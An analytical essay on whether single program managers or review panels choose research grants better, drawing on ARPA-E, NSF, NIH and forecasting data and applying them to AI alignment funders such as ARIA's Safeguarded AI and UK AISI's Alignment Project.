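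The study's two ways of choosing projects also differ in more than the number of people deciding. ARPA-E's directors could see the outside reviews, so Goldstein and Kearney compared discretion plus review with review alone. For review alone, they used a ranking of written scores, without the discussion an NIH panel would have. We can't tell from the ARPA-E data how a DARPA manager who consults nobody would do.

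The project began as consulting work for a National Academies assessment of ARPA-E, and Kearney invests through a firm that supports some companies the agency funded. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong, but the working paper has not been peer reviewed, and no one seems to have repeated the analysis at another agency.

### Golden tickets

If a reviewer's strong support for a proposal deserves more weight than an average score gives it, a funder can act on that support without hiring a program manager. The funder can give each reviewer a golden ticket, which lets them choose one proposal to fund, as a manager could.

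The longest-running example is the Villum Experiment, a program of the Danish foundation Villum Fonden, where each reviewer has had a "decisive vote" since 2017. After nine years, there is no published evidence on whether the proposals reviewers rescued with that vote did better or worse than others. According to Wang, the published study of the program used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees perceive risk.

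Reviewers would usually have a proposal to use a ticket on. Wang examined votes on 239 proposals that the Swiss National Science Foundation rejected in one call, and 53 (22%) had at least one reviewer who placed them above the funding line.

To test whether such lone supporters tend to be right, Wang used the 10,625 machine-learning papers mentioned earlier, which the International Conference on Learning Representations rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang imagined that the conference had extra places each year, equal to 10% of the papers it accepted, and filled them by several rules. Wang then measured the citations the chosen papers received over about two years, as a percentile among that year's submissions. The table compares each rule with drawing lots.

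| How the rule fills the extra places | Gain over a lottery (percentile points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Wang measured lone support by the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. Choosing papers by average score beat choosing them by lone support by 7.75 points (4.35 to 11.09). Wang treated 5 points as the smallest difference that mattered, and by that standard choosing by lone support was practically equivalent to a lottery. However, Wang set the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results, and the equivalence did not hold with half as many extra places.

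A single high score predicts citations, as the second row shows, but only because papers with one high score tend to have high averages. Wang checked this by pairing papers from the same year with the same number of reviewers and the same average score. In each pair, one paper had a reviewer who scored it high enough to accept (for example, 8, 4 and 3) and the other did not (for example, 5, 5 and 5). Across 698 pairs, the difference in citations was 0.17 percentile points, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8.

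The ARPA-E results give this limited support. Directors preferred projects that at least one reviewer had rated especially highly, but the projects they selected without such a rating did about as well as the rest. Those projects were 7 percentage points more likely to lead to a publication and 5 points less likely to lead to a patent application, with standard errors of 7 and 8 points.

Golden tickets still have a defense, since Wang's test differs from real use in four ways.

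- A citation percentile covers only the first two or three years, which puts any rule that finds slow-starting novel papers at a disadvantage.
- The papers were finished, and a rejected paper can go to another conference. A rejected proposal may never become a project, so a rescue matters more.
- An average hides the rare success that golden tickets are for. If one rule picks nine papers at the 40th percentile and one at the 100th, its average is 46. A rule that picks ten papers at the 50th percentile beats it, even if the first rule's best paper founded a new field.
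- A high score costs a reviewer nothing, while a golden ticket is scarce. A reviewer who can use only one may choose a proposal for reasons that never appear in a score.

There is no data on whether reviewers choose better when golden tickets are scarce. Lone supporters could also have been right about the three in ten papers for which Wang had no citation records. Still, anyone who wants golden tickets because average scores hide good work has to explain why the largest test found so little of it.

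The United States may soon provide better evidence, though there are no results yet. NSF's technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023. It is already piloting the idea, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*. COSSA, an association of social science organizations, also reports that the White House has recommended golden tickets to agencies generally. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes trials across the agency, according to Wang. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the request links these trials to a new office for the scientific study of research. NSF announced this Office of Metascience in September 2026 and says it will assess new initiatives, "scaling what works and retiring what does not."

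A trial could be simple. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors golden tickets, suggests that NIH could choose at random which study sections use them, then track how novel and influential their projects are. This would show whether giving reviewers the power improves a panel's choices overall, but not whether any particular ticket was well used. For that, a funder could honor a random half of the tickets and follow the other half as a comparison group, provided it was willing to tell reviewers that a ticket gave a project only a 50% chance of funding.

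### Discretion that staff seldom used

ARPA-E's directors used their authority on about half of their projects. NSF gave its staff similar authority, but they mostly did not use it.

NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research program ran from 1990 to 2006. A researcher discussed an idea with a program officer and sent in a few pages, and the officer could fund it without outside review. Grants were at first limited to $200,000 and two years. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, count 4,972 grants worth $284 million. NSF allowed its officers to spend up to 5% of the budget this way, but a 2001 review found they were spending 0.6%.

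The grants did reach some researchers who feared rejection by review panels. A quarter of the grantees who answered a survey said an extremely important reason for applying was that reviewers would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or at odds with accepted thinking. One grantee wanted to show that gene activity in a honeybee's brain affects its behavior. He had no theory to build on, and geneticists did not consider the honeybee a suitable animal for such work. The grant paid for his first results, larger grants followed, and the work became one of the foundations of a new field, sociogenomics.

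Wagner and Alexander report that more than 10% of the grants led to spectacular success, "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry". The National Academies had suggested that about 3% of research projects might be transformative. The 10% figure can't be taken literally, because it would mean about 500 new fields from 4,972 grants. It is based on what grantees and program officers reported about their own projects, supported by citation counts. There was no control group, and Wagner and Alexander think a valid one was impossible. They also take the high success rate as a sign that officers were too cautious, since a risky program should fail more often. That may be right, but a generous definition of success would also produce a high rate.

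Their data on follow-up grants are easier to interpret. Among grantees who later submitted an ordinary proposal based on their exploratory work, 73% had won funding by the time of the survey, compared with about a quarter of ordinary NSF proposals at the time. Program officers may have picked strong researchers, but the high rate also fits the idea that reviewers accept unusual work more readily once there are results. If so, an officer with $50,000 to spend can get a novel idea past a panel that would have rejected the plan alone.

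Wagner and Alexander suggest that officers used so little of the money because NSF may not have rewarded staff for taking risks. The reluctance continued after NSF replaced the program with two others, EAGER for early exploratory work and RAPID for urgent research. Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for reform of science funding, quotes a 2014 report in *Science* that EAGER was spending a fifth of what some senior officials wanted, because many program officers were uncomfortable about doing without outside reviewers. In 2021 NSF made the fewest EAGER grants since the program's full launch in 2010. RAPID grants jumped in 2020, when Congress wanted quick research on Covid-19, and then fell back.

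Good Science Project's explanation is that everyone at such an agency approves of peer review, so the thought of a colleague questioning the decision is enough to deter an officer from skipping it. It recommends that leaders tell staff they are expected to use their discretion. NSF's *Funding Information* currently gives no budget target for potentially transformative research. In a later article, Good Science Project proposes program managers whose only job would be to make small, fast grants, so they would be neglecting their job if they didn't make them.

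That proposal would bring NSF closer to ARPA-E, where discretion is the norm and nobody has to defend using it. ARPA-E's directors also leave after a few years, while a permanent officer has a career to protect. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, but the two agencies differ in many other ways, including what they fund. NSF's experience does show that giving existing staff more authority, with no other change, may leave a funder with nearly the same grants as before.

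### When NIH staff depart from the scores

The grants that NIH staff funded despite rankings in the bottom half did better than their scores predicted, but there were few of them.

A larger group of low-scoring grants came from the 2009 economic stimulus. NIH's heart, lung and blood institute used the extra money to fund 165 standard research grants that its funding line would have excluded, alongside 458 that had met the line. According to Wang, the 165 had shorter terms and smaller budgets but received about as many citations per dollar, after adjustment for field. Because the extra money let the institute go further down its list, this is better evidence about whether the line separates stronger grants from weaker ones than about whether staff choose well.

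The evidence least favorable to staff comes from the Kirschstein awards, a prestigious NIH program for training researchers. Here too, reviewers make recommendations, and program staff and institute leaders then use some discretion in choosing. Researchers who compared the two steps found that the reviewers' recommendations predicted better science and a later independent research career more closely than the discretionary choices did. But a training award depends on judging a person, and NIH reviewers seem to agree more about people than about research plans, so this finding doesn't show that reviewers would also beat staff at judging an untried implant.

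NIH's recent changes will produce much more evidence of this kind. Without funding lines, staff have to decide many more cases themselves. If NIH also withholds exact scores, staff will have to choose among the top quarter of applications without knowing how reviewers ranked them. Researchers could later check whether the staff's choices or the hidden scores predicted results better. That would be a fairer comparison than ARPA-E's, where directors saw the scores before choosing. But researchers would still lack results for the rejected applications, and NIH would have to release the data.

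### How much of premise 5 rests on DARPA

The evidence from ARPA-E supports part of premise 5. One person with real authority chooses a different portfolio, with more contested projects, and nothing shows that it is much worse. There is also no good evidence that it is better. Supporters of program managers cite DARPA for that claim.

DARPA's reputation rests largely on a few enormous successes, above all its early support for the research behind the internet and GPS. Goldstein and Kearney note that people often use these successes to justify the agency's spending over the decades. They also note that research on DARPA has been mostly qualitative and treats the choice of projects as only one part of how managers work. The other parts of the job might explain the successes, as might the amount of money or a military ready to use the results.

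A few famous successes are also weak evidence of how well a method of choosing programs works. Suppose that one in 1,000 programs chosen by panels has a result as big as the internet, and that managers would double the rate to two in 1,000. That improvement would be very valuable, but detecting it reliably would require comparing more than 20,000 programs of each kind, far more than any agency will ever run. DARPA's record is therefore compatible with managers being twice as good as panels, equally good or somewhat worse.

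Supporters claim that managers find the rare project that changes everything, an advantage that ordinary statistics could miss even if it were real. They can reasonably say that a funder has to act on judgment here, and that testimony from people who worked at DARPA is worth something. But they can't say that the method has been shown to work. In its submission to the White House in favor of more powerful program officers, IFP calls DARPA, ARPA-E and NSF successful examples but concedes that there is more evidence about the problems of American science than about effective solutions.

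ARPA-E's program directors chose among different ways of reaching their programs' technical targets. An alignment grantmaker who wants to reduce a measurable fault in a model is in much the same position, so the ARPA-E results are a reasonable guide. But a grantmaker deciding whether to fund theories of agency or experiments on current models is also choosing the target. That is closer to what DARPA's managers do when they design a program, and it is the least studied part of the job.

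"Capable" may be the most important word in premise 5, and there is almost no evidence about it. The ARPA-E figures are averages over all the directors, good and bad. Goldstein and Kearney learned from interviews that some directors wanted a mixture of safe and risky projects in each program, while others preferred risky ones throughout. But each director had made too few decisions for the researchers to measure these differences, let alone tell which directors had chosen well.

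## Can one person's judgment be checked?

Opponents of program managers say that a funder should give decisions only to managers whose quality it can judge (premise 6), and that this requires shared standards for judging the projects they choose (premise 7). Supporters reply that a funder needs only checkable judgment, meaning that an outsider can later determine its quality at reasonable cost.

An outsider could check a manager in four ways:

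- Results: how many of the manager's projects succeeded?
- Forecasts: did the events the manager predicted happen about as often as the manager said they would?
- Stated reasons: do the reasons the manager wrote down for a grant hold up?
- A second judge: would another capable person have chosen the same proposals?

### Results

Judging managers by results takes an agreed definition of success and a large number of grants. Suppose one manager's projects succeed 20% of the time and another's 10%. The first manager gives the funder twice as many successes for the same money, but the difference is hard to see. The usual standard is a statistical test that detects a real difference 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of grants each manager must make is roughly:

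n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a manager who succeeds 20% of the time from one who succeeds 10% of the time would take about 200 grants each (7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01). Few program managers make that many. ARPA-E's battery program funded ten teams, and the first round of the UK's Alignment Project funded 60 projects. Two managers splitting rounds of 60 equally would need nearly seven rounds. If success is rarer, at 2% and 1%, each manager would need about 2,300 grants. Only very large differences show up quickly, such as 40% against 10%, which would take about 30 grants each.

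Supporters of program managers can fairly object that this is a standard for scientific proof. A funder deciding which of two managers to keep only has to do better than a coin toss. If the 20% manager and the 10% manager have each made 20 grants, a funder that keeps the one with more successes, tossing a coin if they tie, will keep the better one about 81% of the time.

That figure assumes that people can correctly tell successes from failures. If they mislabel one project in five at random, whether it succeeded or failed, the apparent success rates become 32% and 26%. Detecting the difference would then take about 900 grants on each side, and the funder with 20 grants from each manager would keep the better one only about 66% of the time. So premise 7 is partly right, because disagreement about success makes results less informative, though not useless.

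In alignment research, the people who decide what counts as progress may belong to the same school of thought as the manager. Their mistakes would then all favor that manager, which is worse than random mistakes because judging the manager on more grants would not correct them. This is less of a worry when the manager funds work on measurable faults, because success is then measured by test scores.

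Judging managers by results also affects what they fund. A manager who expects to be judged in three years has a reason to prefer projects with quick, clear outcomes. Some alignment researchers worry about this because they think today's experiments can't reveal the most dangerous failures of advanced AI.

### Forecasts

Forecasts provide evidence about a person's judgment faster than results do. A manager who makes 20 grants and attaches five predictions to each has 100 to score, although those about the same grant will tend to come true or fail together. Each prediction needs a date, a probability, wording precise enough that it could be shown to be wrong, and someone to score it.

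Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has collected such predictions for years, and Prieto (2022) analyzed them in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* The organization's grant investigators write an internal case for every grant they recommend, with an optional section for predictions. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Another gave a 20% chance that researchers would test a Covid-19 vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers before July 2022.

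By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had marked 743 of those as true or false, and 382 of the 743, slightly more than half, had come true.

The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they considered 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. The clearest exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only a little more than half the time, but there were only eight of these. In later replies to readers, Prieto reported several further checks that suggested slight overconfidence overall but didn't provide strong evidence for it.

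Good forecasters are well calibrated, and they also give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't, a quality called resolution. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but the forecasts won't help a funder tell which events are more likely. The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

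The staff's average score was 0.217, while saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though on different questions. The staff's score breaks down approximately as follows:

0.217 = 0.250 (always saying 50%) + 0.004 (calibration errors) − 0.037 (resolution)

Perfect resolution would have subtracted 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who always said either 69% or 31% would also have subtracted about 0.037. The staff therefore did better than a coin toss, but not by much. Prieto reports an explanation from a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but resolution takes research, and the staff made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes.

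The study also has weaknesses that Prieto acknowledges. The person who made a prediction usually scored it as well, and may have chosen easy events or interpreted ambiguous outcomes generously. About 45% of the predictions that were due had no true-or-false score, often because staff wait to score them until a grant comes up for renewal. Staff made predictions only for the grants they recommended, so the predictions can't show whether they were right to turn other applicants down.

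The more serious limitation for the argument about program managers is that Open Philanthropy published figures only for the whole organization. Prieto notes that calibration varied a lot between individuals, and investigators can see their own records on an internal dashboard. Open Philanthropy therefore has some of the data needed to compare its grantmakers, but outsiders don't have that data.

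### Whether milestones show judgment about alignment

The predictions covered all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including animal welfare and vaccines, and many of them were about hiring, output or renewal. A grantmaker might predict that a new alignment group will hire three researchers, publish two papers on deception in AI systems and win a renewal. If all three predictions come true, this shows that the grantmaker understands the group and is honest about uncertainty, but a group can do all three things without making any AI system safer.

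Predictions of renewal are especially weak evidence of good judgment, because a grantmaker with a settled but mistaken opinion of a grantee would still get them right. One example in Prieto's study is an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant.

Another investigator gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years. This forecast is closer to the question of value, and it turns a judgment of quality into a prediction that can be checked. But it only tests the grantmaker's judgment if the expert is independent. If they belong to the same school, the forecast is about that school's opinion. Grantmakers would learn more by naming experts from two or three rival schools when they make the grant and predicting what each would say. A grantmaker who could reliably predict which projects would impress the skeptics would have evidence of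 good judgment that few people in the field have now.

Predicting the distant payoff directly is unlikely to help. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, and the information needed to score even the precise ones could be hard to find.

Forecasts about technical questions are a better compromise. For example, researchers can find out within a few years whether a method that finds planted flaws in small models will also find them in larger ones, and the answer would affect which projects people of different schools fund. A manager with a good record on twenty such questions would have given outsiders a real reason for confidence. None of Open Philanthropy's published examples are of this kind.

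### Stated reasons

A funder can also ask managers to write down why they chose a project before anyone knows how it turned out. An outsider can then check whether the facts were right, whether the manager applied the same criteria to other proposals, and whether the reasons changed later to fit the outcome. These checks don't require a shared standard of success, but in a field without one, they can't show whether the manager gave each consideration the right weight.

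The best-documented case in alignment is Safeguarded AI, a program of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency modeled on DARPA. David "davidad" Dalrymple, its first program director, published a thesis in early 2024. It said the program would show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees of safety, and that this would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. ARIA set aside £18 million to adapt AI models to this work.

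In November 2025, shortly before applications closed for the second phase of that funding, ARIA canceled the competition. Dalrymple explains the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every recent AI model had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply most of the abilities the money was meant to develop. He told colleagues he would probably select no applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved on a call.

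The program's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematically checking AI-written software and other systems, with cybersecurity as the first application. Her reasons are that AI progressed faster than the first thesis assumed and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

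Both theses are public, so an outsider can see which expectations failed. Dalrymple's main reason for canceling was also a forecast, and it should be fairly clear by the time the program ends in late 2027 whether general-purpose models acquired the abilities he expected.

The case also shows a limit of this kind of check, because the published reasons fit two opposing readings. Supporters of program managers will see a director who admitted an error and saved £18 million from a project that had lost its point, while critics will see one who misjudged the most important trend in his field. The change also makes the program's results harder to use as a check, because ARIA will now judge a different program from the one Dalrymple designed. Managers who can redefine the target have a flexibility that panels rarely have, which makes their failures harder to detect.

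Some rejected applicants to AI safety funders want every grantmaker to score each proposal on written criteria and explain any decision that doesn't follow the total score. This would make decisions easier to compare, but applicants could learn to write proposals to score well, and a score for "strategic judgment" would still be one person's opinion.

### A second judge

A funder could give the same proposals to a second manager, who decides without knowing what the first one chose. This is the quickest of the four checks because nobody has to wait for the projects to finish.

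Suppose two managers each pick 10 proposals from the same 50. Picking at random, they would share two on average. If they share three, the portfolio depends mostly on whom the funder hired. If they share eight, they may both be good at recognizing quality, or they may have the same taste. Without an agreed measure of success, the overlap can't show which, because the second manager is no more of an authority than the first. To find out, the funder would have to support some of the proposals they disagreed about and see what happened, and would again face the difficulties of judging by results.

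A second judge can do something narrower, though. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose this for computer-science conferences, where reviewers have no reliable way of knowing whether a judgment of a paper's novelty or significance is correct. They recommend four rules:

- The person who writes a critique should not be able to turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject on their own.
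- Another person should first check whether the judgment is clear and supported by evidence.
- Judgments should remain open to challenge and reversal.
- Influential reviews that later prove poorly supported should stay visible in the record.

These rules don't require anyone to know the right answer, because the second person checks whether the evidence supports the claim. Researchers who disagree about the purpose of alignment research can often agree on that. If a program manager worked under these rules, a critic from a rival school could point out that a grant's rationale misreports an experiment, even if the critic would never have funded that kind of work. But a well-supported rationale for a bad research agenda would pass, so the rules protect a funder against carelessness more than against bad judgment.

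### How four alignment funders decide

Safeguarded AI puts one director in charge but has other people check the director's judgment. ARIA published a selection process for both phases of the competition. In the first phase, the director and at least three expert reviewers, two or more of them from outside the agency, assess each full proposal. The second phase, which ARIA canceled, called for at least two reviewers besides the director. Reviewers do not average their scores on the separate criteria to get an overall score, and ARIA tells them that it expects proposals to be strong in some respects and weak in others. No reviewer can advance or reject a proposal. The director recommends whom to fund, defends the choice at an internal meeting and may change it there, and the chief executive gives final approval. ARIA drops a proposal early for poor quality only if the director and a technical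 staff member, working separately, both find it too weak.

UK AISI's Alignment Project relies on a panel, but according to UK AISI's guidance, each funder in the program's coalition may score applications by its own criteria. Grantees receive payments as they report on milestones, and AISI reviews a final report to check whether the project delivered what was agreed.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, assigns each application to one fund manager, who scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. If nobody else scores the application, one manager's opinion decides it. If a second manager does, a 5 from the first passes the 2.9 threshold only if the second gives at least a 1. The fund deliberately recruits managers with different principles and has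 no common criteria.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises private donors, several recommenders assess each application. Applicants see the recommenders' comments, but not who wrote them, and can respond in a round of follow-up questions.

| Funder | Who decides | What is public | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | A program director, with the chief executive's approval | Both theses, the selection process and the funded projects | Whether the forecasts in the theses come true |
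| UK AISI, Alignment Project | A panel, with scores from coalition members | The criteria and the list of grants | What became of funded projects |
| Long-Term Future Fund | One investigating manager, plus any others who score | Grants, and examples of what it would fund at different budgets | Whether its grants match the examples |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several recommenders and the donors | Recommended grants | How projects turned out, but not who backed them |

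None of the four makes it easy to check one person's judgment. ARIA names its directors and publishes their general reasoning, but directors justify particular selections only inside the agency. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several judges, but they are anonymous, so applicants cannot trace a bad judgment to a person.

The Alignment Project could produce the best evidence, because it has finalists to compare. Researchers could follow the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down and see how many went ahead elsewhere. If coalition members scored the same proposals separately, the coalition also has data on how much a government institute, a foundation and an AI company agree about alignment research. AISI's guidance doesn't commit it to publishing either kind of data. The Long-Term Future Fund could also check, at low cost, whether its managers' scores predicted how grants turned out.

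### Who answers for a mistake

Supporters of program managers argue, without relying on any measurements, that one person is easier to hold accountable than a panel. When a manager makes a bad grant, the funder knows who made the decision and can ask for an explanation or replace the manager. When a panel turns down a good proposal, the decision rests on an average score, and each member can truthfully say that one vote made little difference.

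ARIA's directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Safeguarded AI got a new director in this way after almost three years. A panel has no equivalent handover, in which a new person takes responsibility and may change course.

The argument has force, but replacing someone is not the same as holding them to account. ARIA's directors leave on a schedule, usually before anyone can know whether they chose well. Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI from the start, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser, so the handover gave the program continuity rather than an independent judgment of Dalrymple's choices. Outsiders also notice only some of a manager's mistakes, because they can question a grant that failed but can hardly ever question the rejection of a project that never happened.

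Panels could also do more to trace errors to individual reviewers. A funder that kept each reviewer's scores could find out over several years who tended to be right. It would even have an advantage over a funder with one manager, because reviewers score rejected proposals as well as funded ones. It would still have to learn how some of the rejected projects turned out.

The opposite case is that alignment has had very few funders, so one manager's mistake does more harm than it would in a subject with hundreds, where applicants can go elsewhere. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, while ARIA had allotted £59 million to Safeguarded AI over several years. The £18 million that Dalrymple redirected after one conversation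 and a call was more than the Alignment Project's entire budget at its launch.

One person with that much influence also affects what others choose to work on. Young researchers learn which ideas get funded, and an applicant who thinks a manager is wrong has a reason not to say so in public. Review gives someone else the standing to object. It can also catch conflicts of interest, which are common where funders and researchers know one another well. At ARIA, directors with a conflict must withdraw, and another director handles the proposal.

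Review by advisers limits a manager less than it seems to, though. ARIA's reviewers can tell a director that a proposal is weak, and the director may still fund it after justifying the choice to others at the agency. The reviewers would constrain the director more if the funder published their objections when it announced the grant, or at least published the director's reply. Dalrymple's decision could still have taken days rather than months, since review after a decision causes less delay than a vote before it. Applicants would also learn what the disagreement was about.

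### Several managers instead of one

Dividing the money among several program managers would partly answer this objection. An applicant could apply to another manager after a rejection, and a funder could compare managers who judged similar proposals in the same years.

The comparison would be less useful than it sounds. Suppose ten equally good managers each make 20 grants, and every grant has a 15% chance of success. They will average three successes each. About half the time, the luckiest will have six or more. The unluckiest will usually have one or none. A funder that promoted the first and dismissed the second would be rewarding luck. It should move money between managers slowly, unless one has done far worse than the others.

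Having several managers is more useful for covering different ideas than for revealing which manager is best, and how well they cover those ideas depends on how independent they are. In the earlier example, one expert in ten believed in wireless nerve implants, so an applicant had a 65% chance of finding a believer among ten independent managers. If all ten instead took their opinion from the same source half the time, the chance would fall to about 38% (half of 65% plus half of 10%). If they all learned something in the same place that kept them from seeing the value of an approach, the chance would be zero no matter how many managers there were.

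Alignment funders' judgments have many sources in common. Many grantmakers at the large philanthropic funders built their careers in the effective altruism movement. ARIA, Anthropic and OpenAI all support the Alignment Project and also fund work of their own. Recommenders who are formally separate may still not form their opinions independently. One at the Survival and Flourishing Fund told a rejected policy group that he had mainly deferred to what people in Washington said.

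A panel can have the same blind spots. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* sets out the research the institute hopes to fund. The institute concedes that many of its questions concern "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check) and debate between AI systems. It invites proposals on other subjects and refers applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit. This is sensible, but two of the three are AI companies, and an approach that all of them neglect would still be missing.

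A funder can find out how independent its managers are by giving the same 50 proposals to managers with different backgrounds and comparing their choices. The more their choices overlap, the less independent their judgments are. Very low overlap would be ambiguous, since the managers may see different strengths or may just be guessing. A blind spot they all share is harder to detect, because they would all reject the same proposals and the funder would mistake their agreement for good judgment. To look for one, the funder would have to pay for a few proposals that every manager had turned down.
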